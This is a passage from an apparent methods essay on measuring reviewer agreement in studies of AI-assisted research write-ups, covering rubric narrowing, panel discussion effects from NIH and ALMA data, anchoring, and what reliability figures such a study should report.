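Agreement is easy to raise by asking reviewers only about things they already agree on. Suppose that the quality of a write-up in the invented study consists of correctness and importance in equal parts, each with a variance of 0.5. Suppose also that 1.0 of the 1.5 disagreement variance concerns importance. A team that sees low agreement rewrites the rubric so that reviewers score correctness alone:

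| | Overall quality | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviewers | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of one score with quality | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Highest possible correlation with quality, however many reviewers | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With a narrower rubric, the reviewers agree more, but their scores measure quality less well. (The 1.00 figure is based on the assumption that the reviewers come from many schools and make no shared error.) If AI help made write-ups half a point more correct and half a point less important, the narrower rubric, which leaves out importance, would show a benefit of 0.5 points even though there was no overall benefit.

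Definitions can also settle a dispute in favour of whoever wrote them. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their quotation rule assumes good reasons come with cited evidence, an assumption more common among researchers than among many chatbot users. They suggest naming the perspective behind a rubric, scoring the same material from several perspectives and reporting the spread. An alignment rubric that requires every write-up to improve on a baseline would similarly adopt the pragmatic side of the interpretability dispute, and the data would no longer show the ambitious side's view.

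Under Kraus and Kroll's test, a tighter definition is the right fix only when reviewers disagree because the instructions are unclear. Other disagreements need separate lines in the rubric, even if agreement on some of those lines stays low.

### Discussion within and between panels

Discussion reliably makes reviewers agree more. In panels ranking proposals for the ALMA radio telescope, if one member ranked a proposal in the top tenth, the chance that another member did too was 19% before discussion and 34% after, against 10% for random ranking (*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, 2026). The rankings after discussion were not independent, because the reviewers had taken part in the same conversation.

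In the NIH experiment, where panels held separate conversations, discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, give the stages. Four panels with 42 reviewers in total scored 25 applications, with three assigned reviewers per application in each panel:

| Krippendorff's alpha | Within panels | Between panels |
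|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

On one application, the four panels' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 before discussion and from 3.0 to 5.0 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the typical gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 afterwards (p = 0.051). Carnes and Pier add that stronger agreement within panels was correlated with weaker agreement between them (r = −0.61).

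Two features of the procedure exaggerate the contrast. Panel members who hadn't been assigned an application normally had to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announced, which forces some agreement. Each panel also discussed only the better half of its applications, so there was less variation in scores for reviewers to agree on. Still, an earlier Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues cite, with two panels and 65 applications, also found that discussion did not make scores more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* sums up earlier research the same way.

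The videotapes of the meetings suggest a reason. Each panel worked out for itself what a 3 meant, which removed differences in severity within the panel but could create them between panels. Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments, about half an hour in all, in which panel members explained or challenged a score. In one, a reviewer said he had been too harsh and changed his 5 to a 3 after hearing a colleague praise the application.

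The invented study shows how agreement within a panel can rise while the panel's score gets worse. Take panels of three reviewers from three different schools, and consider four things a panel might do:

| What the panel does | Correlation between two members | Correlation between two panels' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't talk | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Moves to the average of its members' scores | 1.00 | 0.67 |
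| Adopts the most forceful member's score | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrects everyone's slips, then averages | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Agreement inside the panel is perfect in the last three rows, so we can't use it to tell whether discussion corrected errors or one person dominated it. In the NIH data, the fall in agreement between panels looks more like the third row than the fourth.

### Recording scores before anyone talks

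Reviewers should write down their scores before any discussion, and the team should base its main result on those scores. The Spearman-Brown formula and the calculation of the best number of reviewers both assume that reviewers' errors are independent, and discussion makes those errors correlated. If six reviewers all follow one colleague, their scores provide about as much information as that colleague's score alone.

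Hearing another reviewer's score is enough to make a reviewer's own score depend on it. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, report that NIH panel members anchor their scores to the ones that assigned reviewers announce. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that disagreement among ICLR reviewers, who also see one another's scores, fell after the authors' replies in both years it studied. It notes that area chairs often encourage consensus, so the fall needn't mean that the replies resolved the disagreements.

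First scores also make it possible to see how discussion changed reviewers' scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* describes a field experiment in which evaluators scored a project, then saw lower, similar or higher scores and could change their own. Those who saw lower scores mostly wrote about the project's methods, novelty or feasibility. Those who saw similar or higher scores wrote more often about confidence in their own judgement, and many who saw similar scores said they agreed with the others. An alignment study could likewise count how many of its reviewers' reasons for revising concern the write-up.

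In comparisons of AI-assisted and unassisted work, discussion can also unblind the panel. If one reviewer says that a write-up reads like AI output, that reviewer's prejudice can shift the whole panel's scores for assisted work, and the bias won't show up as disagreement.

Discussion may also change too little to justify the time it takes. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which it moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. At fifteen minutes per write-up, as in the NIH panels, six reviewers spend a combined 1.5 hours on discussion, a quarter of the time the reviews take. It seems sensible to discuss only the write-ups whose scores differ most, in two groups that don't talk to each other, and to report the revised scores as a second analysis. If both groups revise their scores in the same direction,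 the discussion probably found real mistakes.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge a study's noise only if it publishes the figures behind it. For the design with 30 questions and 18 reviewers, the most useful ones are:

- **Reviewers.** How many scored each write-up, how many there were in total and how the team assigned them: six, 18 and ten questions each. Every individual first score should appear with an anonymous code for its reviewer. Pandita and colleagues note that such codes are usually missing, which prevents anyone from redoing the analysis with the reviewers taken into account.
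- **Reliability, with its interval.** Sixty write-ups with six independent scores each, and an estimated reliability of 0.4 for one reviewer, give a 95% interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.52. Correcting an observed standardised difference of 0.32 for attenuation could then give anything from 0.44 to 0.59. The study should estimate reliability within each group of write-ups as well, where the interval is wider.
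- **Results by school.** The measured difference for each research school, with its own confidence interval, next to the average and the weights behind it.
- **The smallest detectable difference.** With reviewers whose reactions to AI help vary as above, the design has 80% power to detect a benefit of 0.9 points overall and 1.2 points within one school.

Secrecy is a poor reason to omit reliability figures and standard errors. Paskov and colleagues found that three of the 16 uplift trials they discussed would probably never be made public because of proprietary or security concerns, and that published trials often omit important methodological details for safety reasons. A team may have to withhold its tasks or write-ups, but it can report these figures without revealing anything dangerous.
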